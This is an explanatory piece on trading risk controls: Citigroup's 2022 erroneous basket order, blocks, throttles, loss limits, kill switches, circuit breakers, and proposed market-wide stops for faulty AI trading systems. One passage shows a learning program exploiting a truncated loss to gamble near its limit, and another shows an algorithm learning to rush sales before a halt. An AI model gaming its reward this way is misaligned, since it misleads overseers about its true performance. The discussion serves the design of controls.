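The order-entry system could stop an order with a hard block, which the trader couldn't override, or show a warning with a soft block, which the trader could dismiss. The order produced 711 warnings in a single window, 65 of them hard blocks, according to a *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms. The window displayed 18 lines at a time but let the trader dismiss all the soft warnings without scrolling down, which the trader did. A second window showed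 the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Those numbers make the mistake look easier to spot than it was. The trader had checked the order's value in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price data was unavailable, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. A soft warning for baskets over $100 million also appeared, but the missing data kept it from showing the total. A check that can't get the data it needs should block the order, because the fault that removed the data may also have caused the mistake.

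The hard blocks that stopped $248 billion were set very high. One allowed up to $2 billion for each stock, about 12,000 times the average amount the trader had intended per stock. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had not. The FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident, as would a limit of 95% of each stock's average daily volume, which the bank already used for orders sent by another route.

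Citigroup added both blocks within two weeks and lowered the limit per stock to $250 million. It set the basket limit at $4 billion, the same as in New York and about 70 times the intended trade. One extra zero would have made the order $580 million, which the basket limit would have allowed. A lower limit would catch this mistake but also block some real trades, since the desk was managing a client position of over $1 billion that morning. Soft warnings are useful for orders in this range if they are rare and specific. For example, the system could show only the total and make the trader retype it.

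The choice of algorithm probably prevented a much larger loss. The trader had sent the basket to a VWAP program, which spread the sales over the day, so less than 1% of the $189 billion had traded when the order was cancelled. An objective that rewarded selling quickly would have left far less time to react.

### Alerts, throttles and the first five seconds

RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor algorithms in real time. It sets a five-second limit for alerts, and the firm must act as soon as possible after receiving one.

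Citigroup's trading system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders in the first six seconds, but the team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the team covering for it did nothing about them. The covering staff phoned the bank's trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. The PRA found that a third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

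The trader found the mistake alone, about ten minutes after the sales began, when a risk screen showed a large position in the wrong direction. Cancelling took another three and a half minutes and several attempts. Most of Citigroup's delay therefore came before anyone noticed the mistake, whereas Knight took most of its time to decide what to do and act. Faster alerts would not have helped either firm much.

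A trading system can send many orders before an alert appears, even if the supervisor then responds at once. At Knight's average rate, a system would make 7,400 trades in five seconds. A program that sent one order every 10 microseconds could send 500,000 orders in the same time. A message throttle, which limits the number of orders and cancellations per second, makes the damage in that time predictable.

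A firm can calculate the throttle from the largest unwanted position it can afford. Suppose each order is for at most $5,000, the firm can afford an unwanted position of $3 million, and an alert plus a person's response takes 65 seconds. The program can then send at most 600 orders before the person stops it, or about nine a second. That rate might be enough for an execution algorithm but far too low for a market maker, which would need smaller orders, a higher limit on the unwanted position or an automatic stop.

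RTS 6 requires limits on messages, including cancellations as well as new orders. A market maker that has used up its allowance can't withdraw its old quotes, so the firm should reserve part of the allowance for cancellations. The regulation also requires a throttle that disables a system after a set number of repeated executions and keeps it off until a designated person turns it back on. Such a throttle could have stopped Knight's router within seconds, because the router was repeating the same action for each customer order.

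There is good evidence that throttles work on mistakes their designers didn't foresee. Citigroup's control for orders that generate too many messages caused 226 of the suspensions, though nobody had designed it to catch typing errors.

### Setting thresholds and paying for false alarms

A loss limit stops a program when its losses reach a set amount. Knight used automatic loss limits for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the router. A loss limit should be low enough to stop a fault early and high enough that ordinary bad luck doesn't trigger it.

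The market maker from the staged release earns an average of $1,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $5,000. Suppose each false stop costs $2,500 in lost trading and the expense of closing its inventory. Suppose also that a serious fault happens once every two years and loses money until the loss reaches the limit.

| Daily loss limit | False stops per year | Yearly cost of false stops | Yearly cost of faults | Total |
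|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 64 | $161,000 | $2,500 | $163,000 |
| $10,000 | 7.5 | $19,000 | $5,000 | $24,000 |
| $15,000 | 0.4 | $900 | $7,500 | $8,400 |
| $20,000 | Under 0.01 | About $20 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

A limit of $15,000 is the cheapest of the four. If serious faults happened five times a year, $10,000 would be better. The firm has to guess that frequency, and extreme losses are more common than this calculation assumes. It should therefore treat the result as a starting point and check it against the false stops that occur in practice.

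A loss limit can also teach a learning program to gamble when its losses are close to the limit. Suppose the limit is $15,000, and the program has lost $14,000 and holds a position that is equally likely to gain or lose $10,000 when a company announces its results. If training ends at the limit and records the loss as exactly $15,000, the program's score can rise by $10,000 but fall by only $1,000. The gamble then adds $4,500 to its average score, although its true average gain is zero. To prevent this, the developers should count the whole loss, including anything lost after the stop.

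People often loosen a limit because of false alarms, and may forget to tighten it again. Citigroup's trading system suspended an order once the stock's price had moved 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020 the bank raised this limit to 15% because the pandemic had made markets more volatile, and it didn't review the setting until after the 2022 incident. The control suspended only eight orders that day. The FCA found that a 5% limit would have suspended more orders and reduced the sales.

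A rough calculation shows why the bank raised the limit. If a stock's daily volatility is 2%, it has about a 2.5% chance of moving 5% at some point during the day, so about nine stocks in a basket of 349 would trigger a 5% limit. If volatility rises to 6%, about 270 would. Raising the limit to 15% brings that back down to about nine. But once volatility returns to 2%, ordinary trading will almost never move a price by 15%, so the limit is nearly useless.

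A firm can avoid this by setting the limit as a multiple of volatility, in this case 2.5 times, so that it tightens again when the market calms. The firm should use the previous day's volatility and cap the limit at a fixed maximum. If the limit followed volatility from minute to minute, a faulty program could widen its own limit by moving the price.

RTS 6 allows a firm to send an order that its own limits have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. By design, these steps make overriding a hard block much slower than clicking through a warning.

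### What a kill switch leaves behind

A kill switch cancels a system's open orders and stops new ones. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. They must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, a firm may have to stop all its trading to stop one program, and its staff will be more reluctant to act.

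Stopping a trading system does not undo its completed trades. When Knight stopped its router, it still held $6.65 billion of positions. A stop can also interrupt a properly working system partway through a hedge. Suppose a market maker has bought $10 million of shares and sold only $5 million of futures against them when someone stops the system. The other $5 million is unhedged, so a 1% fall in the market would cost the firm $50,000.

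A smaller incident at Citigroup in 2018 shows how this can happen with an ordinary size limit. A client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so the orders would offset each other. Each order exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit, so the exchange rejected both, as the limit was designed to do. Nothing in the monitoring system showed that the orders were linked. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and sent an order for 2 million shares with no price limit. They didn't see the rejected sale until the auction had closed. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million, according to the PRA.

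RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut a trading system down without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. One option is to let the system send only orders that reduce its positions. A separate program should enforce this limit, since the trading system may be miscounting what it holds.

Stopping can also harm the rest of the market. Suppose five market makers each supply a fifth of the orders in a market, and selling 10,000 shares lowers the price by 10 cents. The same sale lowers the price by 12.5 cents if one market maker reaches its loss limit and withdraws, and by 50 cents if four withdraw. Each withdrawal makes the next price move larger, which pushes the remaining firms towards their limits. In May 2010, some trading firms gave their risk limits as a reason for pulling back. Each firm was protecting itself sensibly, and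 a firm that kept trading with bad data or a broken program might have done more harm than one that left.

ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill-switch logic or alert triggers. It also wants firms that use another company's algorithm to be able to suspend it without the provider's consent. Citigroup made several attempts to cancel its orders, which suggests that firms should also time the whole cancellation procedure with the people who would be on duty.

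### Exchange circuit breakers and the rush before a halt

A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone after a large price move. In the US, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Exchanges also pause trading in individual shares and futures. These rules protect the market, but they usually take effect too late to save the firm at fault. The European index fell by just over 4% during Citigroup's sale, which was too little to trigger a 7% rule.

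Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it. Suppose the market has fallen 4% and will close for the day if the fall reaches 5%. A fund needs cash and can sell immediately, which costs an extra 0.5% in price impact. If it waits, it sees a 60% chance that the market will close first, in which case it expects to lose another 1% overnight. Waiting costs 0.6% on average, so the fund sells now and pushes the price closer to the 5% mark. An execution algorithm with a large penalty for unsold shares could learn to do the same.

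China's experience in January 2016 fits this pattern. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices hit both limits on 4 January and again on 7 January, each time reaching the second within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule on 8 January. Because the limits were only two percentage points apart, traders had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, although bad economic news and other rules were also pushing prices down.

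The US evidence is more favourable. The 7% rule stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and prices didn't reach the 13% limit on any of them. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members included exchanges and trading firms with an interest in the existing system, but the wider gap between the limits may well have helped. Prices also recovered just after the five-second pause of 2010. None of these cases shows what would have happened without a halt, so they are better evidence about how to design circuit breakers than about whether markets need them.

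### Stopping faulty AI across the market

Breeden said in June 2026 that having a person in the loop for every action was unrealistic. In the same speech, she accepted that the Bank of England's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She asked whether markets need guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a crash. She left this for the Bank to explore in its simulation work and did not propose a rule.

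It was still a change of tone after years of insistence that existing frameworks were enough to deal with the risks of AI (Seers, 2026). Members of Parliament had already criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" in January, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

The Bank and the FCA also run an AI Consortium of people from finance, technology companies and universities, whose members had doubts about such stops before Breeden's speech. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a concern that AI agents could shorten decision times so much that kill switches and circuit breakers would struggle to keep up. Some members worried that shutting down one system might also block payments across the financial system. Others asked whether AI really creates new risks compared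 with ordinary algorithmic trading. Members also said that AI systems, unlike ordinary algorithms, may respond differently to the same situation, so a test is a weaker guide to what they will do next.

By June the discussion had moved towards limits that firms prepare in advance. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June, one group proposed four steps for a failing AI system: identify the type of failure, detect how it shows up in practice, find the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen beforehand. Knight's experience suggests that in trading, containment should come before diagnosis. Members also discussed separating a language model's reasoning from the ordinary code that acts on it, so that the code could enforce limits on the model's decisions. These are members' views, not Bank policy.

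A market-wide stop aimed at AI would be harder to design than an ordinary circuit breaker, which reacts to the price and so works without anyone knowing why the price is falling. An AI stop would have to identify which orders came from AI systems, and possibly which of those systems were faulty. Many trading programs combine a learned forecast with conventional code, so it isn't obvious which would count as AI. Stopping all AI systems could also remove most of the market's buyers during a crash. Limiting the systems to smaller or slower orders, which Breeden's wording allows, would keep some of those buyers.

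National borders can also limit what a stop does. Citigroup's mistaken order came from a trader at its London business on a UK public holiday, and the shares were sold on exchanges in 13 other European countries, so a stop that covered only UK markets would have had no effect.

Regulators could instead ask firms to use their own kill switches. RTS 6 already requires that regulators and exchanges can always reach the staff who monitor a firm's algorithms. But an official who phoned ten firms in turn, at three minutes each, would need half an hour. A market-wide stop for fast programs would therefore have to be mostly automatic, and somebody would have to decide how many false alarms to accept.
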